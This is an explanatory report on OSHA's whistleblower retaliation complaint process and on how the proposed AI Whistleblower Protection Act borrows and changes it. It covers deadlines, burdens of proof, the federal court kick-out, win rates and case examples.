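# The OSHA Whistleblower Complaint Process as the Model for AI Whistleblower Law

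## How does a retaliation complaint move through the Department of Labor?

Whistleblower retaliation law forbids employers to punish workers for reporting wrongdoing, whether by firing them, demoting them or doing anything else that might deter a reasonable employee from speaking up. The United States has no single law of this kind for private employers. Instead, Congress has written protections into separate statutes, each covering a particular industry or subject. Twenty-five of these statutes have workers file their complaints with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Department of Labor agency that inspects workplaces for hazards. They cover subjects including trucking, railroads, nuclear power, food, tax and securities fraud. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act ("the AI bill"), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give people who work on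 artificial intelligence much the same route.

OSHA is a safety agency, but it also handles retaliation complaints from workers who report securities fraud, mostly because of delegation. OSHA enforces Section 11(c), the retaliation clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. As Congress protected other workers from retaliation, it repeatedly assigned enforcement to the Secretary of Labor, who delegated it to OSHA, according to OSHA's *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2022). In these cases OSHA investigates the alleged retaliation and does not decide whether the plane was unsafe or the accounts were false. In one of the manual's examples, an employer suspends a roofer for reporting a lack of fall protection, and her whistleblower complaint concerns only the suspension. Inspectors handle the hazard itself, or in other industries a partner agency does, such as the Federal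 Aviation Administration (FAA) or the Securities and Exchange Commission.

OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* proposes moving enforcement of the 24 whistleblower laws other than Section 11(c) to a new Office of Civil Rights within the department, along with 38 of the whistleblower program's 114 positions. The statutes assign these duties to the Secretary, so the stages of a case should stay the same even if a different office handles it.

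### One complaint, stage by stage

The procedure that matters most here was originally for airline workers. Congress enacted it in April 2000 in an aviation law known as AIR21, short for the Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century, and it is codified at 49 U.S.C. § 42121(b). Several other laws use parts of it, including Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 corporate fraud law. In 2020, Congress extended AIR21's protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

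Suppose an airline mechanic tells the FAA that a supervisor signed off an inspection nobody had done, and the airline fires her on March 1. She has until May 30, 90 days later, to file a complaint with OSHA. She can do it by telephone, in any language and without a form, but not anonymously, according to OSHA's *How to File a Whistleblower Complaint*. Late complaints are nearly always dismissed. Not knowing about the deadline is no excuse, and neither is having spent the time on a union grievance or a private lawsuit. But if she mistakenly sent her retaliation complaint to the FAA within the 90 days, OSHA will normally treat it as filed on that date, because the FAA has no power to give her the job back.

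An investigator then screens the complaint, usually by interviewing her. Under the statute OSHA may not investigate at all unless she makes a "prima facie showing", which means allegations that would, if true, suggest retaliation. There are four elements:

- she made a report that the law protects;
- the airline knew of it or suspected it;
- the airline took some action against her;
- the report contributed to that action.

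She need not have been right about the inspection. A reasonable, good-faith belief that someone broke an aviation safety rule is generally enough.

If the complaint falls short, OSHA offers to close it quietly, without sending it to the airline. If she agrees, she gives up any right to object. She can instead insist on a formal dismissal. OSHA then sends the complaint to the airline, and she can take the dismissal to a judge.

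If the complaint passes, the Secretary must notify the airline and the FAA of the allegations and the substance of the evidence. In practice, OSHA sends the airline a copy of the complaint and asks for a written response. The airline can stop the investigation at this stage by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway.

Otherwise OSHA has 60 days from receiving the complaint to investigate and issue findings. For a complaint that arrived on May 30, the deadline is July 29. The investigator represents neither side. Much of the investigator's work is testing the employer's explanation by checking whether the mechanic did what the airline accuses her of, whether other mechanics got the same penalty for it, and whether her managers' attitude changed after the report. OSHA then decides whether there is "reasonable cause" to believe that retaliation occurred,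 a somewhat lower standard than the one that applies at a hearing.

Nothing happens automatically if the 60 days run out. The mechanic may ask OSHA to stop investigating and issue findings based on the evidence it has, which OSHA calls expedited case processing. This gets her to a judge sooner, but OSHA may have dismissed her complaint by then. OSHA may grant the request when the evidence so far does not show reasonable cause, or when it favors her so strongly that further investigation would not change the result.

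If OSHA finds for the worker (a "merit finding"), it issues a preliminary order requiring the airline to give her the job back, with back pay and compensatory damages, and to cover her reasonable legal costs if she asks. Before ordering reinstatement, OSHA normally sends the employer a summary of the evidence and gives it 10 days to respond. In rare cases where she cannot return to the job, OSHA may instead order "front pay", a wage for a set period.

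Either side then has 30 days, until August 28 in this example, to object and ask for a hearing. If neither does, the order becomes final and no court can review it. If the airline objects, its objection suspends everything in the order except preliminary reinstatement, which means the worker is supposed to be back at work while the airline is still fighting the case.

Making the employer comply with a preliminary order may be harder. The statute's enforcement clauses cover orders "issued under paragraph (3)", which are final orders, while preliminary orders are issued under paragraph (2). OSHA maintains that the Secretary can sue in federal district court to enforce both, but an employer could argue from the wording that the clauses don't cover preliminary orders.

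The hearing takes place before an administrative law judge, a Labor Department official independent of OSHA's investigators. OSHA's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Taxpayer First Act* (2022), the rule for a tax law that follows the same stages, calls the hearing "de novo", meaning that the judge considers the case afresh rather than reviewing OSHA's findings. OSHA normally takes no part once it has issued findings, so the mechanic or her lawyer must prove the case against the airline. Under the two laws that cover truckers and seamen, government lawyers usually argue OSHA's side before the judge, but they may decide not to, for instance because the worker has a lawyer.

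The losing party can petition the Administrative Review Board, the department's appeal body, which chooses whether to take the case. Section 42121 mentions neither the judge nor the Board. It assigns the whole process to the Secretary of Labor, who must issue a final order within 120 days after the hearing ends, and it adds no time for the Board's review.

Either side has 60 days after the department's final order to petition the federal court of appeals for the circuit where the violation occurred or where the worker lived at the time. The court reviews the department's decision without holding a trial. The order stays in effect during the review unless the court suspends it, and since 2024 the FAA may fine an employer that disobeys a final order. The parties can settle at any time before the final order if the department agrees.

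Every stage has a deadline in days except the hearing, which the department must conduct "expeditiously". Excluding the hearing, the time allowed from complaint to final order is 60 + 30 + 120 = 210 days. Ten of the laws discussed below let a worker go to court after 210 days, though Congress may not have arrived at the figure this way.

### Who has to prove what

Most firings have more than one cause, and AIR21 handles this by splitting the burden of proof into two steps. The worker must first show that her report was a contributing factor in the firing. OSHA adopts a court's definition of a contributing factor as anything that "tends to affect in any way the outcome of the decision", so the report need not be the main reason. If she succeeds, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her without the report. OSHA takes this standard to mean "highly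 probable or reasonably certain".

Suppose the mechanic had also filed her paperwork late three times in six months. Nine days after her report to the FAA, her manager emails personnel that "with the late paperwork and now this FAA business" it is time to let her go. The email is enough to prove the first step, that her report contributed to the decision, even though the manager was also bothered by paperwork that really was late.

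The case then depends on what the airline would have done with a mechanic who filed late but reported nothing. If two colleagues with the same record got written warnings, the airline will almost certainly lose. If it has a written rule of dismissal after the third late filing, and has applied it to all five mechanics who reached that point, it will probably win despite the email.

In close cases, the outcome can depend on the standard of proof, so the choice of standard matters a great deal for a new whistleblower law. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the airline would have fired the worker even if she had not made the report. (The number is only an illustration, since judges don't state findings this way and the law sets no percentage.) Under AIR21 the airline loses, because 60 percent is not "highly probable". Under the Clean Air Act and five other environmental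 laws, the worker must show that the report was a "motivating" factor, which is a little harder, but the airline would win because it would *more likely than not* have fired her anyway. Under Section 11(c), the worker must prove that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report, and she loses because the chance of that is only 40 percent.

### The kick-out

Many of these laws let a worker take the claim to federal district court if the Secretary has not issued a final decision within a set number of days after the complaint, as long as the delay is not due to the worker's bad faith. Only the worker can use this option, which lawyers call the kick-out.

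A "final decision" is a ruling by the Board, a judge's ruling that has become final, or OSHA findings to which nobody objected in time. A worker whose complaint OSHA has dismissed can therefore still take her case to federal court, provided she objected and the waiting period has passed. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the court hears the case afresh ("de novo review"), and neither OSHA's findings nor an unfinished hearing binds it. She must send the department a copy of her court complaint within seven days of filing it, and OSHA closes its own file.

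Fifteen of the 25 laws have a kick-out, according to OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024). The table sorts all 25 by waiting period.

| Kick-out | Laws | What the worker must show about the report |
|---|---|---|
| After 180 days | Anti-Money Laundering Act; Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act; Sarbanes-Oxley; Taxpayer First Act | Contributing factor |
| After 210 days | Affordable Care Act\*; Consumer Financial Protection Act\*; Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act\*; FDA Food Safety Modernization Act\*; Federal Railroad Safety Act; MAP-21 (motor vehicle defects); National Transit Systems Security Act; Pipeline Safety Improvement Act; Seaman's Protection Act; Surface Transportation Assistance Act (trucking) | Contributing factor |
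| After 365 days | Energy Reorganization Act (nuclear) | Contributing factor |
| None, but a hearing before a judge | AIR21 | Contributing factor |
| None, but a hearing before a judge | Clean Air Act; Superfund law (CERCLA); Federal Water Pollution Control Act; Safe Drinking Water Act; Solid Waste Disposal Act; Toxic Substances Control Act | Motivating factor |
| None, and no hearing before a judge | Section 11(c); Asbestos Hazard Emergency Response Act; International Safe Container Act | But-for cause |

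\* The worker may also take the case to federal court within 90 days of OSHA's findings, though she may need to object to the findings first to keep that right.

AIR21 has no kick-out. The chart marks it "No," and section 42121 contains no such clause. In fiscal years 2018 to 2023, OSHA recorded 484 determinations in AIR21 cases and no kick-outs, compared with 325 kick-outs under other laws. This is easy to get wrong because Sarbanes-Oxley combines AIR21's burden of proof with a kick-out of its own, and people tend to call the combination by AIR21's name. An aviation worker whose case has stalled can ask for expedited processing. She can also seek mandamus, a court order compelling an official to carry out a duty, but that would only make the department act on her claim, without bringing the claim itself before the court.

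### Section 11(c), where the government must sue

Section 11(c) works differently, and so do the asbestos and shipping container laws in the last row of the table. A worker who complains of retaliation over workplace safety has only 30 days to file. OSHA cannot order the employer to do anything, so if its investigators think the complaint has merit, they refer it to the department's lawyers in the Office of the Solicitor. If those lawyers want to bring the case and the Department of Justice gives permission, the Secretary sues the employer in federal district court.

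If either set of lawyers declines, OSHA dismisses the complaint. The worker then has 15 days to ask OSHA's national whistleblower office to review the dismissal. She cannot demand a hearing before an administrative law judge or take the case to court herself, so if the government's lawyers remain unwilling, she has no further recourse under Section 11(c), even with good evidence. The mechanic under AIR21 might spend years on her case, but she can pursue it without anyone's permission.

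People mix up the two routes. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, a law firm's note for employers, describes OSHA investigations in general as ending with referral to the Solicitor, but that happens under only three of the 25 laws. The mistake is understandable because Section 11(c), one of the three, accounted for 2,309 of the 3,243 cases that OSHA opened in fiscal year 2023, or 71 percent. Figures for all OSHA whistleblower cases therefore mostly cover workers who had no kick-out and no right to a hearing.

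## What does the AI Whistleblower Protection Act copy, and what does it change?

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Anyone who refused stood to lose their vested equity, shares they had already earned. The promise had no end date and covered even criticism based on public facts, according to Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025). One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had nearly $2 million in equity at stake, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). He refused to sign. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms, but the law did not change, so another AI company could still propose something similar.

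In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to confidentiality agreements that kept them from voicing concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not help them, because it mostly protects people who report illegal activity, and many of the dangers that worried them were not illegal.

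Grassley had worked on whistleblower laws for decades. He and Senator Patrick Leahy wrote the whistleblower clause of Sarbanes-Oxley (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In 2024 his office obtained a letter from whistleblowers to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (Luskin, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*). In it, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get approval before disclosing anything to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower award. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. Grassley also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about them.

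Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Senate bill, S. 1792, on May 15, 2025. Its six original sponsors were three Republicans (Grassley, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley) and three Democrats (Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the House version of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), H.R. 3460, introduced the same day.

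### Who may report what, and to whom

The Senate text of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) protects employees and independent contractors, including former ones. An "employer" is anyone in commerce who pays such a person for work. Sarbanes-Oxley mainly covers public companies and their contractors, and Congress had to amend it in 2010 to make clear that it reached their subsidiaries. The AI bill avoids that problem by covering public and private employers, whether or not they develop AI. It could cover a hospital that breaks federal law while using a diagnostic model.

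People could report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the current state of the art. A violation includes any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It also includes a failure "to appropriately respond" when AI may present a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety.

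The danger clause addresses the letter's complaint about risks that are not illegal. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose own tests show that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that employees think are easy to get around, and publicly misstates the test results. It is uncertain whether any of this breaks the law. An employee who reported it to a government agency could rely on the danger clause without having to establish whether the company broke the law.

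The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. Gitau and colleagues say the wording about failing to respond appropriately has no precedent in federal whistleblower law, and they want Congress to remove it. The whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief, as under AIR21.

The AI bill protects reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists. Sarbanes-Oxley and the Anti-Money Laundering Act both refer to a "Federal" regulatory or law enforcement agency, but the AI bill omits the word "Federal", so a report to a state regulator probably counts. However, a breach of state law alone would not be an "AI violation".

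### Which laws the wording comes from

The National Whistleblower Center's campaign page, *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, compares the bill's procedure with that of Sarbanes-Oxley. The two procedures are much the same, but most of the bill's wording comes from a newer law, the Anti-Money Laundering Act, which Congress enacted in January 2021. That law's whistleblower section, *Title 31 § 5323* of the U.S. Code, and the AI bill both forbid employers to "blacklist" a whistleblower and cover "post-employment" as well as employment. Sarbanes-Oxley mentions neither. Their clauses on internal reports, the kick-out, jury trial and remedies match almost word for word.

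The AI bill sends complaints first to the Secretary of Labor, under the "rules and procedures" of AIR21, section 42121(b). It takes that phrase from Sarbanes-Oxley (18 U.S.C. § 1514A). It also copies the Anti-Money Laundering Act's language on "the legal burdens of proof", which brings in AIR21's two-step test. If the Secretary has not issued a final decision within 180 days, the whistleblower can take the case to federal court (the "kick-out"), where either side can demand a jury.

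The AI Whistleblower Protection Act's wording on double back pay and the time limits for going to court appeared earlier, in the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Dodd-Frank's whistleblower section (15 U.S.C. § 78u–6) lets people who report securities violations to the SEC go to court without involving the Labor Department.

| | AI bill | Sarbanes-Oxley | Anti-Money Laundering Act | Dodd-Frank |
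|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Labor Department | Labor Department | Labor Department | Federal court |
| Time to complain to the department | 90 days, through AIR21 | 180 days | 90 days, through AIR21 | Not needed |
| Kick-out | After 180 days | After 180 days | After 180 days | Not needed |
| Longer limits on suing (3, 6 and 10 years) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AIR21 burdens of proof written in for court | No | Yes | No | No |
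| Jury trial written in | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reinstatement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Back pay | Double | Single | Double | Double |
| Clause against waivers and forced arbitration | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Awards for tips | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The AI bill could cause a dispute over the burden of proof in court. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly applies the AIR21 burdens to both Labor Department complaints and lawsuits, while the AI bill applies them only to complaints. An employer could argue that the ordinary meaning of "because of" therefore applies in court, and that the worker must prove she would have kept her job if she had said nothing. The worker would answer that the kick-out moves the same claim to a different forum and should not make it harder to prove. If the employer won that argument, a worker could lose in court on the same evidence that would have won before an administrative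 law judge. Congress could prevent the dispute by copying the sentence in Sarbanes-Oxley that applies the AIR21 burdens to lawsuits.

A successful worker would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages, legal costs and any other appropriate remedy. Doubling matters less for someone who can find work quickly, because OSHA's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act* (2025) requires investigators to take a worker's interim earnings into account when they calculate back pay. If an engineer on $300,000 a year spends six months out of work and then finds a job at the same salary, she loses $150,000 in pay, and the employer would owe her $300,000 before interest. If she finds the new job after one month, the employer would owe her $50,000 before interest.

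The AI bill also keeps AIR21's unclear wording on whether courts can enforce preliminary reinstatement. Judges have disagreed on this question. OSHA cites a 2010 ruling by a federal district court in Tennessee in support of enforcement, but acknowledges that the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, decided the other way in 2006.

The bill would bar any "contract, agreement, policy form, or condition of employment" from waiving or altering its rights and remedies, including one that requires arbitration or mediation before a worker seeks relief. A company could not defeat a retaliation claim by producing a nondisclosure agreement. Sarbanes-Oxley and the Anti-Money Laundering Act also make agreements to arbitrate future disputes under those laws unenforceable. The AI bill has no such provision and refers only to arbitration "prior to seeking relief". An employer might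 try to exploit the difference, though a contract that replaced the right to sue with arbitration would still seem to "alter" that right.

The AI bill also offers no awards to whistleblowers, while the Anti-Money Laundering Act and Dodd-Frank pay them between 10 and 30 percent of the money the government collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. And unlike the other three laws, the AI bill has no sentence preserving workers' rights under other federal and state laws. Leaving that sentence out would not normally remove state protections, but including it would avoid an argument about whether they still apply.

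### Two clocks

The AI bill contains limits of three, six and ten years, but a worker appears to have much less than three years to take the first step. The National Whistleblower Center appears to be badly wrong about that step when it describes the time for filing a claim as "a minimum of three years" and adds that this gives people time to find a new job first.

The long limits apply only to a lawsuit in federal court. A worker must complain to the Secretary of Labor before bringing that lawsuit. The bill sets no deadline of its own for the complaint, but it adopts the procedure in section 42121(b), which allows 90 days. Congress lengthened the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline from 90 days to 180 in 2010 by writing the longer period into the statute.

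The Anti-Money Laundering Act has the same structure and the same long time limits as the AI bill. OSHA's 2025 rule for that law gives workers 90 days to file a complaint, citing section 42121(b), and mentions the three-year and six-year limits only for lawsuits. OSHA would very likely read the AI bill the same way.

Suppose the bill has become law, and an AI company tells an engineer on March 3, 2027 that it is firing her, effective immediately. She has until June 1 to complain to the Labor Department. If she files on April 1, she can go to court after September 28, when the 180 days end, if the Secretary has issued no final decision. If she files on June 1, she must wait until after November 28. If she spends the summer looking for a job and doesn't contact a lawyer until September, she has probably lost her claim under the bill, even if her evidence is strong.

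The 90 days start when the employer has made its decision and told the worker. If the company had told her on February 17 that March 3 would be her last day, her deadline would be May 18.

The second deadline limits how long she can wait before moving her case from the department to court. The bill bars a lawsuit brought more than six years after the violation "or" more than three years after the worker learned, or should have learned, the material facts. Read literally, either limit alone ends her right to sue. If the engineer understood on the day of her firing why it happened, she must sue by March 3, 2030.

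Gitau and colleagues instead describe the limit as six years or three, "whichever is later", with a maximum of ten. Those words are not in the bill, but their reading has some support. The bill separately bars any suit after ten years, which would be pointless if every suit were already barred after six. To give the ten-year limit some purpose, a court might let a worker who discovered the facts late sue after the sixth year. For the engineer, the later of the two dates would be March 3, 2033, though it would be unwise for her to rely on it.

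A final decision can also end a worker's chance to sue before any of these dates. OSHA's position under the Anti-Money Laundering Act is that once the Secretary has issued a final decision, even long after day 180, a worker can only appeal it and cannot start a lawsuit. If the engineer wants a jury, she has to sue before the Secretary issues that decision.

### Where the proposal stands

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, not to the Judiciary Committee, which Senator Chuck Grassley chairs. Twenty-two groups wrote to the labor committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support, according to Grassley's office. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial industry opposition and thought the bill as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to act.

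Grassley and Coons had already proposed similar protections in June 2026 as an amendment, SA 6115, to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues call the protections "nearly identical" to the original and consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say it adds protection for contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered them. The wording may still be changing, since the National Whistleblower Center lists amendment language from July 2026 as the most current.

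Obernolte, one of the bill's sponsors, has also put forward a rival proposal with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On June 4, 2026, they published a draft of this much broader law to collect comments before introducing it, as the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte announced in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Section 113 would forbid AI companies to retaliate against employees or independent contractors who lawfully report "a violation of federal AI law", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office. The remedies, including reinstatement and double back pay, resemble those in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. But the summary does not list security lapses, or dangers that break no law, among the things a worker may report, and it does not mention the Labor Department or a kick-out.

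The draft would narrow that first gap by adding federal AI requirements that a company could violate. AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An engineer who saw her company ignore its plan could then report a legal violation. If the plan didn't cover the danger she had found, she might have nothing to report under section 113. The AI bill would still protect her if the danger was substantial and specific and the company had failed to respond appropriately.

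The draft would also suspend for three years state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the draft as making the leading state protections against retaliation a national standard. Whether workers in those states would be better off would depend on how much of their existing protection survived the suspension. General employment laws would remain in force, but a whistleblower clause inside a state AI law might not.

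## How often do complainants win, and how long do they wait?

OSHA seldom rules for the worker. In fiscal years 2018 to 2023, OSHA made 19,003 determinations in whistleblower cases, of which 203, about 1 percent, were merit findings. Another 24 percent were settlements. The table shows the sum of the yearly figures for five laws that use AIR21's burden of proof and, for comparison, Section 11(c).

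| Law | Determinations | Merit findings | Settled | Dismissed | Kick-outs | Withdrawn | Merit finding or settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 803 | 9 | 156 | 466 | 89 | 83 | 21% |
| Railroads | 1,318 | 20 | 168 | 895 | 122 | 113 | 14% |
| Airlines (AIR21) | 484 | 13 | 81 | 330 | 0 | 60 | 19% |
| Nuclear energy | 159 | 2 | 43 | 91 | 6 | 17 | 28% |
| Anti-Money Laundering Act | 21 | 0 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 7 | 14% |
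| Section 11(c) | 12,957 | 105 | 3,443 | 6,966 | 0 | 2,443 | 27% |
| All laws | 19,003 | 203 | 4,570 | 10,808 | 325 | 3,097 | 25% |

The Anti-Money Laundering Act supplied most of the AI bill's wording, but the 21 determinations under it are too few to learn much from. Even the Sarbanes-Oxley figures vary a lot from year to year. OSHA made seven merit findings under that law in 2017 and only nine in the next six years, according to its *Whistleblower Docketed Cases Received*. Across all laws, merit findings fell from 63 in 2016 to 23 in 2023, although determinations rose slightly.

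Newer data on outcomes is hard to find. In May 2026, the latest year on OSHA's data page for the program was still 2023. The agency's 2027 budget request gives the number of cases for 2025 but not how they ended.

### What a settlement is worth

OSHA's tables divide settlements into "Settled" and "Settled Other" without defining either. According to Safety News Alert, a trade site, OSHA uses the second label for settlements reached after it referred the case to another authority. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, instead distinguished settlements by whether OSHA took a direct part. In GAO's *Whistleblower Protection Program* (2009), OSHA officials say they did so in about seven in ten settlements, and that the parties reached the rest by themselves. GAO's distinction seems to fit the newer figures better. Of the 156 Sarbanes-Oxley settlements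 in the table, 124 were "other", and Sarbanes-Oxley cases are especially likely to involve lawyers, who can negotiate without OSHA's help.

Neither label shows whether the worker got a good deal. GAO read the agreements from fiscal year 2007 and found that Sarbanes-Oxley payments averaged $133,575 but ranged from $5,000 to $775,000. Six airline payments averaged $10,083. Section 11(c) payments averaged only $5,288. Employers can end these cases cheaply, which may help explain why workers settle so often under a law that gives them so little leverage. GAO also found that OSHA had recorded 371 settlements that year, but the files supported only 323. Some of the others were actually dismissals or withdrawals.

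### What the figures leave out

Most complaints don't appear in the table because they never become cases. In fiscal year 2025, OSHA received 14,125 complaints and opened 3,352 cases. Many of the rest had been sent to the wrong agency, so they shouldn't all be counted as losses.

The table also doesn't show what happens to workers who leave OSHA's process for federal court. OSHA counts a Sarbanes-Oxley complainant who does so as a kick-out, whether they win a large verdict or lose. Kick-outs make up 11 percent of the Sarbanes-Oxley determinations.

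Some complaints are weak. Moberly (2012) points out in *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions* that the right win rate depends on how many claims deserve to win, which is probably impossible to find out. He still thinks the Sarbanes-Oxley numbers are lopsided enough to be informative. From the law's enactment in 2002 to the end of 2011, OSHA decided 1,260 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and found for the worker in 1.8 percent of them. At one point it ruled for employers 488 times in a row. His figures exclude 318 settlements. From 2018 to 2023, the rate was 1.9 percent (9 of 475 cases, counting only merit findings and dismissals), so very little seems to have changed.

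### After OSHA's decision

Workers who went on to a hearing did somewhat better, at least in 2007. GAO found that administrative law judges closed 207 cases that year, of which 71, about a third, ended in a settlement or a ruling for the worker. Another 21 moved to federal district court. Appeals to the Administrative Review Board were less promising for workers. The Board decided 50 appeals, dismissed or denied half, and in four cases reversed a judge's ruling for the worker. Only four of the 50 settled.

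These complainants were not typical, since a worker with a hopeless case is less likely to pay a lawyer for a hearing. Moberly's earlier study, *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), found much worse odds for a narrower group. It reviewed more than 700 Labor Department decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley. Again leaving out settlements, OSHA found for the worker in 13 of 361 cases and judges did so in 6 of 93.

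More usefully, he found that two-thirds of the losing cases at OSHA, and 95 percent of those before judges, failed on a deadline or a legal requirement, before anyone decided whether the employer had retaliated. For example, judges often held that the law did not cover private subsidiaries and contractors of public companies. The AI bill's broad definition of an employer should prevent that problem. But missing the 90-day filing deadline accounted for 18 percent of the losses at OSHA and a third of those before judges, and the AI bill would bring that deadline back.

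In cases that reached the question of cause, OSHA found for the worker 10.7 percent of the time and judges did so 55.6 percent of the time. The judges' rate is unreliable because it rests on only a handful of cases. Moberly attributes OSHA's low rate to investigators misapplying the burden of proof, partly because their manual did not describe it correctly.

### Two workers who went to court

Trevor Murray's case shows what can happen after a kick-out. Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, said traders were pressing him to skew his reports. UBS fired him in February 2012. He complained to the Labor Department, waited the 180 days and sued under Sarbanes-Oxley. A jury found for him in 2017, but the Second Circuit threw out the verdict because the judge had not required proof that UBS meant to retaliate. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that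 workers must show that their whistleblowing contributed to the firing but need not prove "retaliatory intent".

That ruling was a major victory for whistleblowers, and it should carry over to other laws with the same burden of proof. But in February 2025, 13 years after Murray was fired, the Second Circuit threw out the verdict again and ordered a new trial. This time it found that the judge had wrongly told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. OSHA defines the term in nearly the same words.

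The two scientists in *Gulden v. Exxon Mobil* (2024), Lindsey Gulden and Damian Burch, won at OSHA. Exxon fired them in 2020, after a newspaper reported claims that the company had overstated the value of its oil assets. In October 2022, OSHA ordered Exxon to reinstate them and pay more than $800,000. Exxon objected and did not take them back, although an objection does not suspend preliminary reinstatement.

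The scientists asked a federal court to enforce the order. Two years after OSHA issued it, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, held that Congress had given courts no power to enforce preliminary reinstatement orders under Sarbanes-Oxley. Courts in that circuit therefore cannot make an employer obey one. An AI company could argue that the AI bill gives courts no such power either.

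### How good are the investigations?

In 2010 the Labor Department's inspector general examined a year of investigations under Section 11(c), Sarbanes-Oxley and the trucking law. About 80 percent lacked at least one of eight steps that the auditors considered essential. According to Moberly's 2012 article, the investigator never formally interviewed the worker in 23 percent of cases and identified no witnesses for the worker's side in 44 percent.

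OSHA did little to defend its record. Its own reviewers, Lucero, Mahlum and Wulff (2010), reported "significant deficiencies" in *OSHA's Whistleblower Protection Program Review*, but also praised the staff's dedication. David Michaels, who then ran the agency, said he did not believe that most of the claims were simply without merit. Lloyd Chinn, a lawyer at a firm that represents employers, accepted that the process needed work but asked what evidence showed that OSHA had reached the wrong *conclusions*. Johnson quotes both in *‘We haven’t done a good job’*, a magazine article named after Michaels's verdict on the program.

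Chinn has a point, since a sloppy investigation can still reach the right answer. But an investigator who never interviews the worker can't easily tell whether the claim has merit. Given the audit's findings, the low win rate is weak evidence that workers' claims are bad, though the audit doesn't show how many were good.

OSHA probably handles complicated cases worst. Between a third and a half of the investigators who answered GAO's survey had received no specific training on Sarbanes-Oxley or AIR21. Officials told GAO that a single Sarbanes-Oxley case took as much work as two to six Section 11(c) cases, because investigators had to learn financial terminology and deal with large companies' lawyers. All of this evidence is more than 15 years old. OSHA has since rewritten its manual but has published no comparable check of whether its investigations have improved.

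### How long it takes

AIR21 gives OSHA 60 days to investigate. By early 2020, the average investigation across all the whistleblower laws took 279 days, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2020). Earlier audits reported averages of 150 days in 2010 and 238 in 2015. At the 2020 pace, the AI bill's 180-day waiting period would run out long before OSHA finished the average case.

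The newest official figure, from OSHA's budget request, is the average age of pending cases, which fell from 187 days in fiscal year 2024 to 151 in 2025. It counts only how long those cases have been open so far, not how long they will take to finish. If cases arrived steadily and each took exactly 300 days, the average age of open cases would be 150 days, because some would be new and others nearly done. OSHA also lowered the average by sending special teams to work on its oldest cases, which helps those workers but does not necessarily make new cases move faster. Its target for 2026 is 260 days, so the agency is not counting on the improvement to last.

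The drop in staff gives some reason for that caution. The whistleblower program had the equivalent of 145 full-time employees in 2023 and has 114 in 2026. Conn Maciel Carey date the drop to 2025, but the budget request gives two figures for that year, 114 in one table and 141 in another. The 141 figure is probably right, because it matches the agency's total and the document labels it "actual". If so, most of the drop came between 2025 and 2026. OSHA plans to complete 2,574 cases in 2026, compared with 3,245 in 2025. Unless it opens far fewer cases than it did in 2025, the backlog will grow.

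A hearing adds considerably to the wait. GAO found that judges took about nine months on average to close an airline case in 2007. Airline cases that went on to the Board took between 469 days and about five and a half years there.

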